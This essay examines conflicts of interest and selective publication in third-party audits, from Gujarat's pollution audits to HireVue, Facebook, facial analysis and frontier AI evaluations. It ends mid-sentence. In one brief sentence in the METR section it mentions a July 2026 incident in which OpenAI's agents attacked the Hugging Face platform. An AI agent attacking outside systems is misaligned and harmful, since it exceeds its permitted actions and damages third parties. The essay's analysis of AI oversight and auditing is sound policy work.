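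A client can also pick a lenient firm, which distorts the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three firms detect 90%, 60% and 30% of serious defects. If a regulator assigns the firms at random, 40% of defective systems will pass on average. If every client hires the most lenient firm, 70% will. Suppose also that 30% of systems are defective and that all three firms pass 95% of the sound ones. Choosing the most lenient firm then raises the chance that a passed system is defective from about 15% to 24%. X seems to have done this when it replaced FTI with BDO, but its motive is unknown.

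The contract gives the client further influence because it sets the audit's scope. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators of frontier AI almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated with each developer. Regulators and the public rarely see what those contracts say about scope, access or the right to publish.

Even auditors who take no fee rely on the client for access. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid awkward findings. Paying the auditor from another source would not remove that pressure.

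### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly third-party audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each plant hired an auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

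Prices suggested that auditors were skipping much of the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. In interviews, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They had randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 continued as before. The new rules changed four things:

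1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this type, so they were not competing for the work.
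4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

A 20% chance of a backcheck is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If the colleges selected visits independently, an auditor who invented the readings for ten visits would have had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked.

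To check how truthful the ordinary audits were, the researchers had the colleges make similar unannounced visits to some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Better firms working under the new rules do not fully explain this result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When the researchers compared the same firm's reports under both sets, the firm still reported higher pollution, relative to the colleges' measurements, at the plants with the new rules.

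The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit.

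The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings unless someone checked them. Backchecks would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Randomly assigning auditors to plants would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus in the second year improved reporting further.

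The new rules to make auditors independent also made no significant difference to how many plants avoided the audit. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no report.

### What carries over to software

Software companies can influence their auditors in all the same ways, so there is good reason to expect similar distortion. It is less clear that the same remedy would work. A college could check an auditor by sampling the same chimney again with the same equipment, but many questions about AI have no such agreed measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that designing tests that measure what assessors want to measure remains "notoriously difficult", and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

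An accuracy bonus could do harm if there is no agreed way to measure accuracy. A regulator that paid AI auditors a bonus for matching a second team's conclusions would reward them for guessing what most auditors would say. An auditor who found a danger that the second team had missed would lose the bonus.

Backchecks would work much better for audits with a defined calculation. A second auditor could recompute the impact ratios in a New York hiring audit from the employer's records, or rerun a test of a medical algorithm on the same patients. Software also has an advantage over factories, because a regulator could require the company to keep an exact copy of the version the auditor tested, while a plant's emissions may change between two visits.

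Software would also make it easier to test auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes the thing being inspected and sees whether the inspector reports it. They regarded backchecks as a good substitute in factories. With software, a regulator could have a developer plant a known flaw in a copy of a hiring tool, such as a rule that marks down applicants from one postcode, and give that copy to the auditor. The share of planted flaws the auditor found would be an estimate of the audit's sensitivity. A precise estimate would take many trials, since an auditor who found 8 out of 10 flaws could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The estimate would also cover only the kinds of flaw someone had thought to plant.

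The market for frontier AI auditors is also very different from Gujarat's. In Gujarat, 42 firms audited the plants in the study's first year, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that assess frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. With so few evaluators and developers, random assignment would repeatedly pair the same ones, so an evaluator would still have to worry about its relationship with each company.

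Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant. The researchers presume that plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. An AI auditor that reports only to the developer may be just as truthful but have much less effect.

### Arrangements proposed for AI

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals for outside assessment of AI that range from ordinary audits to a single independent testing body and government approval before release. The table compares the main ways to choose and pay the auditor.

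| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main pressure on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the auditee, with safeguards | The company | The company | Future business and access |
| Levy or common fund | The company or the fund | Companies jointly | Access, and future business if the company still chooses |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The company at a fixed fee, or a fund | The regulator's preferences |
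| Accredited private verifiers | Usually the company, from an approved list | Usually the company | Future business and access |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | Political control, and access if companies can refuse |

Companies can pay for their own audits without any new law, and this can bring in a lot of money quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, while the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government evaluators, had an annual budget of £66 million.

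The obvious objection is that Anthropic is paying for its own assessment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it may depend less on Anthropic than a small evaluator would. But it helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a commercial interest in the technology beyond this contract.

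Brundage and colleagues would add safeguards to any such arrangement. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and staff moving between auditors and AI companies would observe a cooling-off period. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's certification and rotation requirements had not stopped false reporting. Safeguards are likely to work better if someone also checks a sample of the auditors' work.

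A levy would weaken the link between the fee and the result, because a company would pay the same amount whatever the auditor concluded. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. However, if an industry body runs the fund, the audited companies collectively control the auditors' income. And if each company can still choose who receives its share, it can choose a lenient firm.

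Insurers could pay instead. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate reports. But an insurer mainly needs to know about losses it would have to cover, and some serious harms from AI may fall outside any policy. Brundage and colleagues think the evidence on all these funding models is too limited for them to recommend one.

Assignment by a regulator is closest to the Gujarat scheme, and it would do most to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. But purely random assignment could send the wrong experts, because evaluators of frontier AI specialise. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception by AI models, and SecureBio on biological risks. A regulator could draw at random within each specialty, but some specialties may have only one or two qualified groups.

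A government that assigns auditors can also influence their findings. It could choose compliant auditors if it wanted good news about its country's AI industry, or hostile ones if it had a grudge against a company. A published rule for drawing auditors from the list would limit this, as long as the government could not easily remove those it disliked.

Accrediting private verifiers would let the market grow while keeping out unqualified firms. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would help buyers who cannot judge an auditor's competence themselves. But an accredited firm can still want to please its client, and Gujarat's auditors all held certificates. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could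 protect AI companies more than the public.

Government evaluators don't risk losing a client when they report defects. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have had deeper access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release than most outsiders get. Both must compete for specialists against companies that can pay far more. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff, while the American centre had substantially fewer resources. Governments rarely publish their assessments, and a minister may be reluctant to release unfavourable findings about a system the government uses.

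The shortage of experts affects every arrangement for choosing and paying auditors. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to independent external evaluation, but Brundage and colleagues note that this depends on whether a company can find qualified assessors. The requirement may have little force until qualified assessors are more common.

### The White House accord

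In the United States, the federal government has so far relied on companies to choose their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

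- internal controls that monitor what frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

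The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House then published.

| Deadline | What each company has pledged to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
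| 31 December 2026 | Say how and by when it will introduce technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether it is keeping these promises |

The pledges are still voluntary, and auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet the deadline before an auditor has tested any controls.

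The deadlines create another problem because each company is to hire its auditor up to a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The company will write those standards, and the auditor may have to agree a scope and a fee before either side knows what counts as adequate. During that month, an auditor could press for stricter standards if its position is strong, or accept whatever the company writes if it needs the contract. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the US outlet Semafor, reports that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor had also not yet been fully defined.

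Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not saying who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, as the article discloses. The company sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from such rules.

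That interest is a reason to be careful with the proposed remedy, but the gap exists. Anthropic, on the opposite side of the market, also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The pledge could still make a difference at companies that have had little outside scrutiny. Anthropic was already working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture by mid-October, so the December deadline may change little there. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that Meta and xAI used outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Even a narrow audit of Meta's or xAI's controls might reveal something new, if the auditor can report it.

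### State laws on frontier AI audits

Some states have gone further than the federal government. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes measures that Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws, offered input on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills, so it is not a neutral judge of how well they will work.

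| State | Measure | What it provides, according to the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Frontier AI developers must have an independent third-party audit every year; the law also covers auditors' access and the retention and publication of results |
| California | SB 813 | A state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verifiers |
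| California | AB 1405 | The state sets up a register of AI auditors, and nobody outside it may offer or conduct an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | A legislative commission is to study the licensing of independent verifiers and recommend legislation |

By this account, only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. It also sets a yearly audit cycle, which the White House accord lacks. California regulates who may conduct audits. Virginia has only asked for advice, though its legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

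The coalition doesn't mention a common fund or state assignment of auditors in any of these measures. If companies still choose and pay their auditors, the Illinois requirement will guarantee demand for audits without removing the conflict of interest. California's register could at least let the state exclude a firm that had done bad work. Strict registration requirements might also shrink an already small pool of auditors, which would give companies less choice but leave each remaining auditor with more work than it could do properly.

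### Disputes over evaluators' ties

People also worry about auditors' ties other than funding. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their links to those companies. The critics also object to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about dangers from advanced AI. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers.

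One dispute concerns METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. This addresses the charge that the investigator's spouse was overseeing OpenAI during the work, but not whether the appointment was already under discussion. Curi reports no evidence that the relationship affected the findings.

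SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

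SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no powers that Anthropic cannot revoke. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is weak because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Anthropic would have to explain such a decision publicly, though, after promoting the arrangement so heavily. METR has contradicted Anthropic in print over the company's account of its research speed-up, which is some evidence of independence, but outsiders cannot know which criticisms METR might have softened.

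Strict rules on personal ties would exclude some qualified evaluators. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. A long cooling-off period would have kept that person off audits of Anthropic, but it would also have delayed the use of their knowledge of how the company worked. A narrower rule could bar evaluators from assessing a recent employer or a partner's employer, while letting them assess other companies.

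Any such rule depends on outsiders knowing who the evaluators are. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, Google DeepMind often mentioned third-party assessments of its models but typically did not name the assessors.

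## Which results are published and how they are described

Even a competent, independent audit can leave the public misinformed, because the client may publish the report only if it is favourable or announce a broader conclusion than the auditor reached.

### Missing reports in New York

New York's hiring law requires employers to publish their audits, but each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked how much an applicant could find. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked up 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

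The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have decided that its tool is not covered. It may also have posted the report where it is hard to find on its website, sent its notices by email, or withheld a finished audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer owed one.

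When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check such answers, because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Most of the sample were employers that hire Cornell graduates, so publication may be more or less common elsewhere in the job market.

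The reports that did appear were overwhelmingly favourable. Some employers had posted the same report, so there were 13 different ones. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. Elsewhere the researchers give the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not match their count.

Most of the tools may have had ratios that high, or employers may have published mainly good results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues accept that their data cannot prove selective publication.

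Employers have a clear motive to withhold a low ratio. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while publishing the ratio could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

### How selection changes the pass rate

Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, 60 tools would pass an agreed test, and employers publish 90% of the passes but only 10% of the failures.

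| | All audits | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Fail | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Share that pass | 60% | 93% | 14% |

Every published report could be accurate, and the public would still believe that 93% of tools pass. In general:

odds of a pass among published audits = odds among all audits × (share of passes published / share of failures published)

Here the true odds of a pass are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Employers are nine times as likely to publish a pass as a failure, so the odds among published results are 13.5, a pass rate of 93%. A reader who sees only the 54 published passes and 4 published failures cannot tell this market from one in which 93% of tools pass and employers publish every result.

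Knowing how many audits took place would let readers set limits on the number of passes. With 100 audits, for example, there would be between 54 passes, if every unpublished audit was a failure, and 96, if every one was a pass. Wright and colleagues recommend a common repository of reports in a consistent format. The repository would work best if employers had to register each audit before they knew the result, since voluntary submissions would leave the same gaps as the employers' websites.

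New York's employers do publish some unfavourable figures. In Gerchick and colleagues' later, larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. If employers had suppressed such audits as heavily as in the example, about 91% of all audits would have contained a low ratio. That seems high, even allowing for chance results in small groups, so selection in New York is probably weaker than nine to one.

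### HireVue's announcement

HireVue, whose tools appear in many of the New York audits, voluntarily published an audit before the law existed. For that audit, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, examined HireVue's "pre-built" assessments for people at the start of their careers. These assessments scored recorded interview answers and games on eight traits, such as adaptability. In the use ORCAA studied, the highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

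The table compares ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) with the press release that HireVue (2021) issued on 12 January.

| | ORCAA's report | HireVue's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Pre-built assessments for early-career hiring; "not a comprehensive audit"; custom assessments excluded | An assessment for early-career hiring; no mention of the exclusion |
| How typical the case was | "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business | "a representative use case" |
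| Main finding | "The assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias |
| Fixes | Accepted HireVue's word on their progress | No mention |

ORCAA used "the assessments" to mean the pre-built ones it had examined. HireVue's bracketed addition makes the phrase sound as if it covers all the company's products. In a longer post the same day, *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga (2021), put the company's name inside the quotation without brackets.

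HireVue told The Markup, for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), that it had released the report and named the specific scenario in its announcement. Both are true, although readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Zuloaga added that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. That overlap might justify calling the case representative, but ORCAA had specifically warned against assuming it was. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because more can be learned from hard ones.

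ORCAA's evidence was also more limited than "work as advertised" suggests. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and it reviewed the company's documents. The Markup reported that ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, though Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted ORCAA's access. ORCAA's report contains no impact ratios for the assessments. ORCAA looked at whether the scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but a match would not show that high scorers do the job well.

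The audit still led HireVue to a real problem. The company set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed by ethnicity. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. ORCAA did not report whether the affected candidates then got better or worse scores.

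Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of "ethics washing", and HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had mischaracterised the results. At the time, no regulation specified what an audit had to contain or how a company could describe one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year earlier. According to EPIC (2021), the complaint concerned opaque algorithms and the analysis of candidates' faces. HireVue said on the day of the announcement that it was abandoning the facial analysis.

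### PwC's assessments of Facebook

Facebook's auditor wrote the sweeping conclusion itself. A 2012 FTC order required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent assessor check it every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017. It concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' private information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018).

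Facebook executives learned in December 2015, during that period, that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated users' data, CBS News reported. Fewer than 300,000 people had used the quiz app involved, but it gathered information on as many as 87 million users because it also collected data about their friends. The public version of PwC's report does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC about the misappropriation.

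PwC's assessment for 2013 to 2015 had also missed the problem. It reached the same conclusion as the 2017 assessment, though it covered the period when, according to EPIC, the app's developer was collecting the data. The Department of Justice's complaint against Facebook (2019) states that Facebook ended most developers' access to friends' data on 30 April 2015, 11 weeks into the period covered by PwC's next assessment. PwC then had less chance to catch the collection itself, but it could still have reported that Facebook had discovered the misuse, or that Facebook had privately let more than two dozen developers keep their access.

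PwC's opinion ended with an easily missed qualification. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes it in full: the conclusion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC had judged Facebook against the company's own description of its programme. In a letter to the FTC about the previous assessment, Facebook (2015) described that programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC interviewed employees and observed the controls in operation, but Facebook could pass even if the list lacked an important safeguard.

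The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them data. According to the department, an automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but the company did not review whether the policy met its rules. The department also alleged that when developers broke the rules, the punishment depended partly on how much money they brought in, and that Facebook did not tell its assessor, PwC, about this. PwC could have asked for better safeguards against unscreened apps, but it would have had trouble detecting a practice that its client concealed.

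In 2015 and 2017 the FTC asked about a different gap. PwC had excluded affiliates that operated independently, and the FTC wanted to know how the assessments dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. Facebook and PwC replied that PwC had tested Facebook's controls wherever those companies used them. EPIC, which obtained the letters through a freedom of information request, criticises the FTC for accepting these answers without further inquiry.

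The regulators' response after the scandal was much stronger. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and the FTC (2019) announced new rules for its assessor:

- The assessor must gather and test evidence itself, and must not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert.
- Facebook must not misrepresent anything to the assessor.
- The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- Facebook must report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.

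The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, also sued Facebook. Its *Complaint* (2019) accused the company of making misleading statements in its public filings for more than two years.

The first assessment under the new order was more critical. The consultancy Protiviti called the programme appropriately comprehensive, but it also found "gaps and weaknesses" and concluded in its 230-page report that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Facebook stressed the favourable part in its letter to the FTC. In a public post, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) wrote that the agreement had "improved virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy. These statements are compatible with Protiviti's findings, since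 a programme can improve greatly and still have serious gaps, but they give a much more favourable impression.

### What an audit report should state

A reader needs seven pieces of information to judge how broadly an audit's conclusion applies. ORCAA supplied some of them clearly, as the right-hand column shows.

| Item | What the auditor should state | What ORCAA stated |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The product, the use and the question examined | All three |
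| Exclusions | Anything a reader might wrongly assume the audit covered | Custom assessments, but not code or training data |
| Version | The version tested and the dates | The dates, but no version |
| Data | The source, the sample sizes and any missing groups | No sample sizes or results by group |
| Access | What the auditor inspected and what it took on trust | Interviews and documents; HireVue's word on fixes and data security |
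| Funding and control | Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could edit the report | HireVue as the client, but nothing about fees or editing |
| Unresolved findings | Each open defect, who will fix it and by when | A list of steps "in progress" or "planned", without deadlines |

A client can quote the most flattering sentence of even a complete report. ORCAA put its caveats about coverage on the first two pages and the phrase "work as advertised" on the third. It could have made misuse harder by saying in the finding itself that the audit covered the pre-built assessments and excluded custom ones. Auditors could also require clients to publish an agreed summary alongside any claim about the audit, and keep the right to correct misleading claims in public. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the HireVue audit, which left HireVue to explain it.

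### Confidentiality and reports to regulators

Companies give several reasons for withholding reports. Facebook released only part of an earlier assessment, citing contractual obligations and the risk of exposing security and competitive weaknesses, according to The Journal. It also told the FTC that the withheld material could reveal possible limitations of its privacy programme. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit firm Parity, told VentureBeat that it would be unfair to make companies share all their data and models, particularly start-ups whose main asset is their intellectual property.

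These arguments are good reasons to withhold source code or details of an unrepaired security flaw, but not to hide what the auditor examined or how many serious findings remain open. Users of a privacy programme would also want to know about its limitations.

Legal risk is a harder objection to answer, because publication might discourage companies from looking for defects. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company can't fix and can no longer claim not to know about. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body protects New York employers from liability when they publish their audits. Such protection would encourage publication, but if it were too broad, applicants rejected by a biased tool would lose a remedy. Temporary protection could give employers a fixed period to repair a tool before anyone could use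 the audit against them.

Another option is to give the regulator the full report and the public a summary. Facebook's assessments worked roughly like this, with poor results. The FTC received PwC's reports and still did not uncover the problems with developers. The public got a 54-page version of the 2017 report with more than half of it fully blacked out. The public copy of Protiviti's later report lacked the detailed explanation of the gaps, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

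The arrangement would work better if the regulator had enough staff to question the auditor's evidence and the auditor, rather than the company, wrote the summary. The summary could cover all seven items in the table without revealing any code. For each redaction, the auditor could state whether the conclusion depends on the missing material. METR negotiated the right to do this for its assessment of Anthropic.

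## When audit findings lead to change

After an auditor publishes a defect, someone still has to change the system, restrict its use or withdraw it, and that person usually works for the organisation the auditor criticised. Few researchers go back to check whether this happened, but there is a reasonable record for commercial face analysis, frontier AI models, New York City's enforcement of its hiring law and a welfare algorithm in Amsterdam.

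### Face analysis before and after a public audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classified people in photographs as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a more even mix of skin tones than earlier test sets. All three products had error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

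The researchers sent the companies their results before publishing them. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Product | Named in the first audit | Error rate on darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
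| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies' error rates on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Chance cannot explain such large falls, since the photographs included 271 darker-skinned women and IBM's errors on them dropped from about 94 to 46. The companies' overall error rates also fell, so the improvement did not come from worse results on other people.

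It is tempting to read the table as an experiment in which the researchers named three companies and left two alone. The effect of naming would then be:

effect of naming = fall in error at named companies − fall in error at companies not named

Nobody knows how much Amazon's and Kairos's error rates changed, because nobody ran the 2017 test on their products, but their later error rates limit how large the drop could have been. For Amazon's error rate to have fallen by 17.7 points, as IBM's did, it would have had to start at about 49%, roughly the same as guessing at random. Kairos's would have had to start at about 40%, worse than any of the three named products. So the two companies probably did not improve as much as IBM, and the case for naming companies is somewhat stronger than the missing figures suggest.

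The comparison still does not prove that naming the companies led them to improve, because it covers only five companies and the researchers did not choose at random which to name. Microsoft and IBM had large research groups that might have fixed the problem anyway in the roughly 15 months between the tests. Amazon had also faced public pressure, since the ACLU published its test of the company's face matching in July 2018, although that test concerned a different task and came only weeks before the second audit.

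The companies' own statements are some evidence that the audit mattered. IBM replied to the researchers with results for a new version, and Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded its training data with attention to skin tone, gender and age. But a company can easily present an update it had already planned as a response to its critics.

IBM's answer also shows why a second outside test was useful. The company had tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. The two tests used different photographs and may have used different settings, but anyone who relied on IBM's figure would have thought the problem was almost solved.

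The audited companies soon withdrew or restricted their products. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product, at first for a year and later indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed people's gender, age and emotion. The audits had helped to make face analysis controversial, but so much else happened in between that nobody can say how much they caused these changes.

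### Company responses to findings about frontier AI

Most published findings about frontier AI never get a second test like Raji and Buolamwini's. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues looked instead for public evidence that companies had acted on those findings. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings in stages.

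| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, on a matter that developers' own safety frameworks treat as a possible hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met significant-risk criteria fixed in advance | 179 |
| Of these, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

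An action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly. Only 25 findings received such a response. The 86% applies to the significant findings, not to all 1,120, most of which did not report a hazard of this kind.

Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

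A finding could be among the 154 because the company did nothing or took a step too small to be proportionate. The company may also have fixed the problem without announcing it, or announced a fix without linking it to the finding. A developer that replaces its models every few months could easily correct a flaw in a larger update and never mention it separately.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the share of significant findings on which companies took adequate action, and *d* the share of those actions that they documented with attribution. If every documented response was real, the observed share is the product of the two:

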